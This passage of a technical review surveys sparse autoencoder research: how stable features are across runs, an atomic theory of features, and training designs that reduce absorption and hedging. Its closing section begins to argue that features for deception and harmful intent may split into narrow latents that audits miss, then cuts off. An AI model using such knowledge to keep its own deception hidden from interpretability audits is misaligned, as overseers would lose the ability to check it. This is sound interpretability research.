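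If there are only seven states, seven day latents should be enough, since each latent's strength can represent how certain the day is. A temperature scale has no such limit. But counting latents in wider dictionaries would not reliably distinguish the two cases. Makelov and colleagues found that a property with only two values split into ten or more pieces, while the character count, which looks much more continuous, was divided into nearly the same ranges in dictionaries of different sizes.

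## Is there one set of features that all good dictionaries approach?

An autoencoder can split a two-valued property into ten pieces and a curve into any number of arcs. The latents in one dictionary are therefore not necessarily the model's own units, though they could still approximate them. If a model has a fixed list of features, dictionaries that differ in width, training text or random starting point should become more alike as they improve.

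Leask and colleagues call a list of features *canonical* if it is unique (no different list would do as well), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They concluded in 2025 that no single width of sparse autoencoder gives such a list. They used stitching to show that small dictionaries are incomplete, and meta-SAEs to show that latents in large dictionaries often break down into simpler parts.

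This conclusion is about dictionaries rather than the model. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied two language models, and their dictionaries were all much smaller than the largest ones for Claude 3 Sonnet. Small dictionaries would be incomplete even if dictionaries were gradually approaching a canonical list. The most direct test of uniqueness is to train the same dictionary twice.

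### Same data, different random seed

An autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order, with only the seeds different. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair them one to one across autoencoders, maximising the total cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

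In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared between runs, compared with 42% in dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that reaches zero.

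Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different label. A researcher who trains a single dictionary will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another run would have found. On average, however, latents that recurred in more runs had higher label scores.

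Paulo and Belrose also found that runs shared a smaller fraction of their latents when dictionaries were wider or more latents could be active, and a larger fraction after longer training. L1 dictionaries were more alike across runs than TopK ones. This helps explain why earlier comparisons on GPT-2, including one by Leask and colleagues, found more than 90% of latents in common. Those dictionaries were smaller and used the L1 design.

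### Which latents change?

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 TopK dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. This test is more lenient because it ignores the encoder. About 52% of latents were *stable*, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, recurring in 5% or fewer.

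The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in firing rates. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. This suggests that most of the important latents are ones that nearly every run finds.

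The unstable latents also have something in common across runs, which a comparison of single latents misses. Suppose that one dictionary describes a four-dimensional part of activation space with four perpendicular axes. Another could use

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

These directions are also perpendicular, have length one, and span the same space as the first set. But each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis in that set, so no latents count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

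Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run accounted well for those in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data, where 80 features had their own general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 lay in one shared plane. Every run recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent. By their measure, GPT-2's unstable latents also occupy about 60% of its 768 dimensions, and two regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance.

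Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs in a single run that a latent would recur in others. In their dictionaries for Pythia 70M, latents with many close neighbours were more stable. Crowding was the best single predictor of stability, much better than how often the latent fired. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because a crowded region leaves more room for a different choice of directions.

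The firing of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across runs, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the same latents were recurring. This counts against the idea that crowded latents only appear stable because they share a reproducible region, where each could match a neighbour of its true counterpart. That explanation could still hold for the latents that fail to recur.

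In these dictionaries, fewer latents were stable across three runs when more were active at a time. The stable share was 64% with 64 active and 56% with 128. It fell to 3% with 256, partly because most latents had died. Pythia 70M has only 512 dimensions, so with 256 latents active there are probably many different ways to rebuild the same vector.

### Stable does not mean correct

Some designs are much more reproducible than others, as Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2:

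| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The L1 design is by far the most stable, but it has the worst reconstruction and gave Makelov and colleagues the least control over the model in the name task. A training objective can lead every run to the same mistake, such as absorption, which lowers the loss whatever the seed.

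Stability is still informative, because it distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high label scores. So a latent that recurs in almost every run probably reflects something the model learned, but it may still be a combination of features or a fragment of one.

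### When should two runs agree?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under four conditions, a dictionary trained on a random part of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows. Both runs must have the same objective, both samples must represent the same underlying data, training must get close to the best possible loss, and only one dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents, can achieve the best possible loss. If the last condition fails, the two dictionaries may stay different even with more data.

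Too little training explains some of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and got nearly the same reconstruction quality with 25 to 50 million tokens as with 500 million. The share of latents that closely matched the 500-million-token dictionary was still rising quickly, though, from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. But more training doesn't seem to remove all of the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

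Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if enough data would determine its parameters. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, May 2026) applies this idea to the agreement between runs. Its definition requires two runs with unlimited data to reach nearly the same decoder directions and nearly the same activations on each input, apart from order and sign.

The second requirement doesn't follow from the first. Suppose two runs both learn the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Then the activation vector $(1.6,0.8)$ has two exact descriptions:

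$$1.6\,(1,0)+0.8\,(0,1) \;=\; (1.6,0.8) \;=\; 1\,(1,0)+1\,(0.6,0.8).$$

Both use two latents, so neither is sparser. One encoder could activate the second latent and the other could activate the third, so a reader of the labels would get two different accounts of the same text. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, even with a perfectly stable dictionary.

The problem arises because the difference between the two lists of activations, $(0.6,\,0.8,\,-1)$, is not zero but the decoder turns it into zero. A standard condition from signal processing, the *restricted isometry property*, rules this out. It requires

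$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions, $z$ is any list with few nonzero entries, and $\delta$ is well below 1. Roughly, any small group of latents must have nearly perpendicular directions. There are far too many groups to check, so Nelson and colleagues apply the condition only to latents that fire on pairs of actual inputs. They prove that if it holds, the reconstruction is accurate and the latents occur in varied enough combinations, two runs will nearly agree.

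They then changed the TopK design to meet these conditions. Their latents can have negative activations, a penalty discourages overlap between directions, and the encoder refines its output in several steps. On artificial data, the average similarity between matched directions in different runs rose from 0.61 with ordinary TopK to 0.999 with the new design. The comparison put ordinary TopK at a disadvantage, because the artificial features could be negative and its latents can't.

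On Pythia 160M, the full design had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less reproducible than ordinary TopK, with an average similarity of 0.80 compared with 0.81. The most reproducible design, which scored 0.87, added negative activations and nothing else. Of the 40 latents active at a time, two TopK runs agreed on about 23 for a typical input, and two runs of the most reproducible design agreed on about 31. Because the full design reconstructs so well, Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

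### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed that models do have a fixed list of features, and that dictionaries differ because each finds only part of it. Their theory starts from one postulate, a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every representation is exactly a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed directions, the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero on any input. The directions must also satisfy the lower half of the isometry condition for groups of up to $2K$, so that no two descriptions of an input can be confused. Peng and colleagues call these features *atomic*.

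Their uniqueness theorem justifies the name. Suppose that every combination of $K$ features occurs, in sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary that satisfies the same isometry condition and rebuilds every representation exactly then falls under these rules:

- It can't manage with fewer than $K$ active latents on every input.
- If it has fewer than $M$ latents in total, it needs at least $2K$ active on some inputs.
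- If it has $M$ latents and at most $K$ active, it is the atomic dictionary itself.

The varied strengths rule out combined features such as "blue square", because a single direction can't fit every ratio of blue to square. The requirement that every combination occurs is much stronger, and many pairs of properties will never appear together in real text.

Peng and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof language Lean, so the main doubt concerns the postulate that atomic features exist, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. They point out that someone who finds the conclusion too strong could treat it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

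Real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the model has features, and they reconstruct only approximately. The *recovery principle* covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms in order of frequency. For a dictionary with $m$ latents, define

$$T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

the combined frequency of all atoms after the $m$ most common. If the dictionary may have $K$ latents active and its loss is within a fixed factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom with $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$, where $C$ is a constant. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and the dictionary recovers more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. The theorem guarantees nothing about rarer atoms, so runs can differ there without contradicting the theory.

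The guarantee is weak, however. If frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ with dictionary width $m$. With $\alpha = 2$, making the dictionary 32 times as wide raises that number less than sixfold. With $\alpha = 1$, the Zipf pattern that Templeton and colleagues suggested for concepts, the theorem gives no useful guarantee unless the dictionary has room for almost every atom. In simulations, trained dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

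Another theorem extends the principle to parents and children, predicting that a large enough dictionary will have one latent that fires for the whole parent category and one for each child. This is compatible with the proof that absorption lowers the loss because the two rest on different assumptions. That proof gives parent and child equal strengths, so the child latent can supply exactly the right amount of both. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than its parent. Suppose the child has strength 1 and the parent 0.2. An absorbing latent would add a full unit of the parent's direction, and the parent latent would need an activation of −0.8 to correct it, but activations can't be negative. Absorption then makes the reconstruction worse. Their objective also has no penalty for using a second latent, as long as no more than $K$ are active. Nobody knows how often the strengths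 of real features vary in this way.

### Testing the theory on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries on 90 million texts at nine widths from 512 to 131,072, allowing 32 active latents in the smallest dictionary and 128 in the two largest.

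If wider dictionaries extend the same list, latents from a small one should have matches in all the larger ones. At a width of 4,096, 73% of directions in the Gemini dictionary and 69% in the Nemotron one had a match, with a similarity of at least 0.7, at every larger width. More common latents were more likely to persist, at least in the wider dictionaries, as the recovery principle predicts. For Gemini, they also repeated three of the widths with a new seed:

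| Width | Matched in a second run of the same width | Matched in every wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 55% | 48% |

The rows of the last column aren't quite comparable, because a latent has to match in eight wider dictionaries at the smallest width and in only two at the largest. But at a width of 32,768, nearly as many latents have no match when only the seed changes as when the width changes. Much of the apparent change with width may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

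Matching latents by when they fire, rather than by their directions, lowered the figures at 4,096 to 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. In simulations that satisfied the postulate, with the right number of active latents and no hierarchy, 94 to 96% of latents persisted on a similar test with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The real dictionaries fall well short of this, perhaps because they had the wrong number of active latents or because the postulate is only partly true.

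The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of collections. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Principal components are a rather weak baseline, because they have to be perpendicular and can change a lot with the data. Some pairs also share text, since the largest collection includes all the others. Latents common in both collections were much more likely to match, which is better evidence for the theory.

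To test the third prediction, they took categories from three hierarchies, covering word beginnings, places and species. For each category, they used half of the examples to choose the best single latent and the other half to measure its F1 score. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at one of the two largest widths. If widening a dictionary only replaced broad features with narrower ones, the scores for broad categories should have been falling by then. The result for places depended on an extra step, because no latent reliably detected a city's continent until the researchers embedded a question about it.

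### The feature that came back

In some cases, a broad latent disappeared at medium widths and returned at larger ones. The clearest example is the Gemini latent for words that start with "a". The table shows how many words from four groups the best "a" latent caught at three widths:

| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
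| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate ones for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words. At 131,072, the dictionary had those narrow latents as well as one for the whole letter.

Peng and colleagues explain this with what they call molecules, which are latents that combine several atoms. Suppose that a text about a cat contains the atoms "pet" and "cat", and a text about a dog contains "pet" and "dog". The best dictionary depends on how many latents it can spend on this family:

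| Latents available | What they represent | Active on each text | Is there a latent for all pets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pet", with a little "cat" and "dog" | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | "Pet and cat"; "pet and dog" | 1 | No |
| 3 | "Pet"; "cat"; "dog" | 2 | Yes |

The directions of the "a" latents fit this account. The "ab" latent at width 2,048 was roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction.

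The third row needs two active latents per text, while the second needs only one. A tight limit on active latents therefore favors keeping the combinations, however wide the dictionary is. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents, the same as the largest, the temporary loss of the "a" latent no longer occurred. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This agrees with the results for first letters in Gemma 2 2B, where absorption almost vanished at a high L0. The "a" example is therefore weak evidence that width alone restores lost parent latents, because the original comparison raised the width and the number of active latents together.

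Allowing more active latents can also make dictionaries less consistent. With 128 active, the share of the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary that persisted at larger widths fell from 73% to 59%. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that TopK runs agreed less when more latents were active. The theory requires the right number of active latents, but there is no established way to find it for a real model.

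The molecular account also applies to the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose neighbours include latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Bricken and colleagues would expect such a cluster because similar features have similar effects on the output. Peng and colleagues think the latents are close together because each contains a San Francisco atom, and that a less sparse dictionary would separate out that atom. In the Gemini dictionaries, the median similarity between latents for different "a" beginnings fell from 0.14 at a width of 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072, where twice as many latents could be active. But these dictionaries come from an embedding model, which doesn't predict the next token, so Bricken and colleagues' explanation for clusters may not apply to it.

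### Embeddings, thresholds and curves

The same difference limits all the tests, because these dictionaries describe one finished vector per text, while dictionaries for chatbots describe vectors that later layers still compute with. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream. Their experiments also compare directions and firing patterns without intervening on the models, so they don't show that either model uses the persistent latents as units.

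The threshold of 0.7 is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of up to about 46° between matching directions. If "pet" accounts for 70% of the squared length of both a "pet and cat" and a "pet and dog" latent, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to each other, the similarity is 0.7 and the two latents count as the same feature. Peng and colleagues partly addressed this by counting only pairs in which neither latent had another possible partner. The share of matches between collections hardly changed, at 25 to 57%. This makes widespread confusion between similar latents less likely, although a latent could still be paired with the wrong partner if its true counterpart were missing.

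The postulate is hardest to reconcile with continuous features. If $K$ is at least 2, its isometry condition doesn't allow three atoms to lie in one plane, but a dictionary needs at least three latents in the plane of a circle to cover it in arcs. Peng and colleagues respond that several ordinary atoms can trace out a curve if their strengths vary together, and they found small groups of latents that recovered the shapes of dates and colours. But a group of latents can reconstruct a curve even if its members aren't the right units. If the concept really is continuous, no one set of directions along the curve is correct, so we should not expect different runs to find the same set. The individual latents would then be unstable while the space they span stayed the same, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found. To test this, one could check whether latents for colour or temperature recur less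 often across seeds than equally common latents for yes-or-no properties.

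## Can training keep broad features whole?

A broad latent can return in a large enough dictionary, as the Gemini latent for words that start with "a" did, but it would be better not to lose it at all. Ordinary training does not reward keeping it, because absorption makes the activations sparser. Several groups have therefore changed the training to penalize losing the broad latent.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

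In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a set $M$ of cut-off points. For Gemma 2 2B, these were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes activations for the whole dictionary, and BatchTopK keeps the largest.
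2. The decoder rebuilds the input using only the active latents among the first 2,048.
3. It adds the active latents from the next group and rebuilds the input again, continuing until it has used the whole dictionary.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the five errors.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,w_i \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

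where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual extra term for dead latents. A latent among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, and one in the last group contributes only to the fifth. The early places therefore tend to go to latents that help on a lot of text.

To see why this discourages absorption, take a parent latent in the inner dictionary and a child latent outside it. If the child has absorbed a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ when both features are present. The full reconstruction is still perfect, but the inner one is missing $\delta p$, which adds $\delta^2$ to its squared error. With an L1 penalty on the full dictionary, absorption changes the loss on such an input by

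$$\delta^2 - \lambda\delta.$$

Ordinary training has only the second term, so full absorption is best. With both terms, the best value is $\delta = \lambda/2$, or 0.1 when $\lambda = 0.2$. The parent latent then fires at 0.9 instead of not firing at all.

The measured effect on first letters was large. At an L0 of 40, the results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
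| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

A main latent that fires on far too much can still have a low absorption rate, but the Matryoshka latents also worked as detectors. On 35 classification tasks, single Matryoshka latents beat single BatchTopK latents at every L0. Matryoshka also did considerably better on *spurious correlation removal*, where researchers train a classifier on data in which, for example, nurses are always women, remove the latents for gender, and check whether the classifier can still identify the profession. Label scores were about the same as for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer.

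Bussmann and colleagues also give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but also one for female names that still fired on both.

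Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries for the newer Gemma 3 models, uses a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features*. But Matryoshka dictionaries showed no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which features to expect, and they did slightly worse than other designs at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this is because the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 uses up much of its capacity.

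### Hedging

The inner dictionaries have a different problem because they are narrow. When a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, its latents pick up parts of the missing ones. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this *hedging*, because the latent represents two features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

Their simplest example has two features and one latent. Feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 on a fifth of those and nowhere else. Ideally, the latent would point straight at feature 1. But suppose that it can turn towards feature 2 by an angle $\theta$. Leaving out the bias and any sparsity penalty, the reconstruction error is lowest when

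$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,P(\text{both})}{P(\text{feature 1 only})} = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.20} = 0.5,$$

so $\theta$ is about 13° and the latent contains 0.24 times as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. The average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. The latent that Chanin and colleagues trained had a ratio of about a quarter, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not correct it.

Hedging and absorption both distort latents, but under nearly opposite conditions:

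| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | Sparsity | Accurate reconstruction |
| Where it is worse | Wide dictionaries | Narrow dictionaries |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Does each feature have a latent? | Yes | No |

If two features are negatively correlated and only one has its own latent, that latent also includes a negative component of the other. Such pairs are common in language, so hedging could affect almost every latent.

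Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in real dictionaries by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing to train it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now cover. This effect was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some hedging remained even at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to stylesheets in HTML, and the old latent that changed most in that direction was for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link stylesheets. Making a dictionary narrower to avoid absorption therefore produces more hedging.

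A Matryoshka autoencoder has the same trade-off between absorption and hedging, because each inner level has to rebuild the input with few latents. Chanin and colleagues propose multiplying each level's loss by a weight $\beta_m$. Absorption gives the parent's encoder a negative component of the child, and hedging gives it a positive one, so the right weight can make the two components cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents.

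On Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. This weighting did better than both equal weights and an ordinary dictionary on probing, splitting and one test of removing a concept, and absorption stayed low. But spurious correlation removal worked better with more weight on the inner levels, for reasons they don't fully understand. They also show that a single weight cannot always correct every latent.

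Keeping the parent feature may also make its children easier to lose. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues consider a dictionary whose inner level always contains the parent. A latent for what distinguishes a child is then worth using only if the penalty $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$, the error the latent removes. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and three children present, $\lambda$ must be below 0.25, whereas an ordinary dictionary would keep separate child latents up to 0.375. The argument is heuristic, but their experiments on artificial data showed the predicted shift.

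### Penalising overlap

Other designs keep a single dictionary and add a penalty. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises latents with very similar decoder directions. A child latent that has fully absorbed its parent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, so absorption raises the penalty, as does having a "blue square" latent alongside a "blue" one. The compute the method needs grows only in proportion to dictionary width. Levinson points out that the method treats all pairs of latents alike, which is a drawback if the model itself gives related features similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues expect.

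Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty that also depends on how latents fire across a batch of inputs. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and add

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert + \lVert Z_j\rVert\big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity (or zero if negative) and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations over the batch. The length $\lVert Z_i\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Suppose that a parent feature is present on 25 inputs and its child on five of them, always at strength 1:

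| | Parent latent | Child latent | Total activation | $\lVert Z_i\rVert + \lVert Z_j\rVert$ | $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 on 25 inputs | 1 on 5 inputs | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 |
| Full absorption | 1 on 20 inputs | 1.41 on 5 inputs | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.5 |

An L1 penalty favours absorption because it depends on the total activation. The new penalty is zero without absorption and about 3.8 with it. Jin and colleagues prove that their combined length rises with absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked.

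On Gemma 2 2B, C2R had less absorption and splitting than BatchTopK or OrtSAE, and its reconstructions were as good as BatchTopK's. Matryoshka had even less of both, but it was the only design whose reconstructions noticeably worsened the model's predictions. C2R also had the lowest similarity between latents, but this is weaker evidence because its training penalises similarity directly. Jin and colleagues warn that the penalty may suppress separate features that have similar directions.

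### Fixing the tree or the order

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assigns parents to latents. It sets a child latent's activation to zero unless its parent is active, and its loss sums the errors after each level of the tree, much as in Matryoshka. During training, it periodically moves dead children to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

They argue that firing together isn't enough to make one latent the parent of another. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for words such as "weekdays" and "morning" also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so by the usual test the time latent was a parent of the political one. They therefore trained a probe for each child's concept and required both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to be among the five closest to the probe.

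With about 24,000 latents for GPT-2 Small, Tree SAE found many more pairs that passed this test than other designs did, though some of the pairs it assigned still failed. It performed about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, and had better reconstruction. Its main drawback was a large number of dead latents, since a child can't fire or learn while its parent is inactive.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the Matryoshka idea to every prefix of the dictionary, treating each as a dictionary of its own. They hoped that different runs would then find the same latents in the same order. On artificial data with 100 features, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.81 with their method, compared with about 0.5 for Matryoshka and ordinary autoencoders.

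The results on Gemma 2 2B were less impressive. The order of the latents was more consistent between runs than Matryoshka's, but the latents themselves matched less well on average, and reconstruction was slightly worse. Only about the first 1,000 to 2,000 latents were more reproducible. The Gemma experiments also left out the artificial test's training schedule, which froze latents one by one.

### Choosing how many latents fire

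The simplest remedy may be to let more latents fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that the wrong L0 (the average number of latents that fire at once) produces the wrong latents, though researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. The paper's artificial data was made from 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. Dictionaries with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

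The cause is a form of hedging. When too few latents can fire, each one reduces the error by mixing in parts of features that tend to occur with its own. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with exactly the right directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it. The standard plots of error against sparsity would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary.

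Whether L0 starts too high or too low also matters. When L0 started at 20 and gradually decreased to 11 during training, the dictionary still learned the right features, but when L0 started at 2 and increased to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, because directions that mix in the same features are more similar. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Sparse probes also did best at about that L0 on a set of more than 100 tasks. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. However, in one layer of Gemma the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the measure is better at ruling out low values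 than at finding the best one.

There may be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, measurements suggested that some latents fired too often and others too rarely. A very high L0 also lowers precision, as it did for the first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B. Raising L0 from 40 to around 200 is easy and probably worthwhile for many dictionaries, but users should check how it affects the precision of the latents they intend to use.

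### Does the hierarchy come from the model?

In their June 2026 evaluation on image representations, Grandien and colleagues tested whether learned hierarchies make sense. For most designs, they built the hierarchy after training by linking specific latents to general ones that fired with them. They checked whether children were more specific than their parents, whether siblings were alike, and whether the strengths of parent and child were consistent.

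Plain TopK did well on the first two tests, although nothing in its training refers to a hierarchy. About a third of its latents fell into families. This is good evidence that some of the hierarchy comes from the representations.

However, TopK's parents and children did not fire consistently. Matryoshka designs improved this but still showed what Grandien and colleagues call *soft absorption*. The parent latent fires alongside its child, but tends to fire more weakly when the child fires more strongly. An image with an obvious tennis racket could therefore produce a "tennis" activation too weak for a detector with a fixed threshold to catch. Some of this may reflect the representations themselves. The researchers note that a model can have higher confidence that something is an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

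They tested two kinds of Matryoshka autoencoder. One nests dictionary sizes, as in Bussmann and colleagues. It learned mostly broad latents, and its child latents were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. The other nests sparsity levels, so it must reconstruct its input with different numbers of active latents. It was the only design with a substantial hierarchy beyond two levels, though its deeper levels differed little in how specific they were. One of its families grouped swimming pools and billiard tables under a common "pool" latent, which makes sense for an image model trained with captions, since the two share a word.

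The most rigid design, from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), did worst on meaning. It trains top-level latents with low-level latents beneath them, and in this evaluation each parent had exactly 16 children. The children reliably fired with their parents because the architecture required it, but many had no clear meaning or were more abstract than the parent. These results are for images, and nobody has run the same full set of tests on text.

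The Matryoshka loss gives early places to the latents that remove the most error, and it doesn't measure how general their meaning is. Wang and colleagues cite an older proof that in the simplest case, with perpendicular directions and no sparsity, training on every prefix gives principal components in order of variance. A frequent but narrow feature could therefore come before a rare but general one. *SAE++* (2026) also argues that rebuilding the input from prefixes can put latents at the wrong semantic level.

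Many of the broad latents that Matryoshka training keeps are probably real. Linear probes, for example, find first-letter directions in Gemma without any dictionary. The levels are harder to attribute to the model, because researchers choose their number and sizes. A useful control would be to train the same design on artificial data with no hierarchy and count the convincing parent-child pairs it finds.

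## Do safety-relevant features break into pieces too small to use?

Much of the evidence on splitting and absorption comes from first letters, weekdays and other properties that are easy to check. People who audit language models care more about properties such as deception and harmful intent, and splitting might make these hard to find. The argument goes like this:

1. Deception and harmful intent are broad and take many forms.
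2. Capturing most of what a model represents requires very large dictionaries.
3. In a very large dictionary, a broad property may have no latent of its own, only latents for its various forms.
4. Those narrower latents are harder to name, find and gather.
5. An audit that looks for one named latent will therefore miss cases.

The conclusion is largely right, but the most relevant experiments suggest that splitting is only part of the reason.

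### The safety latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

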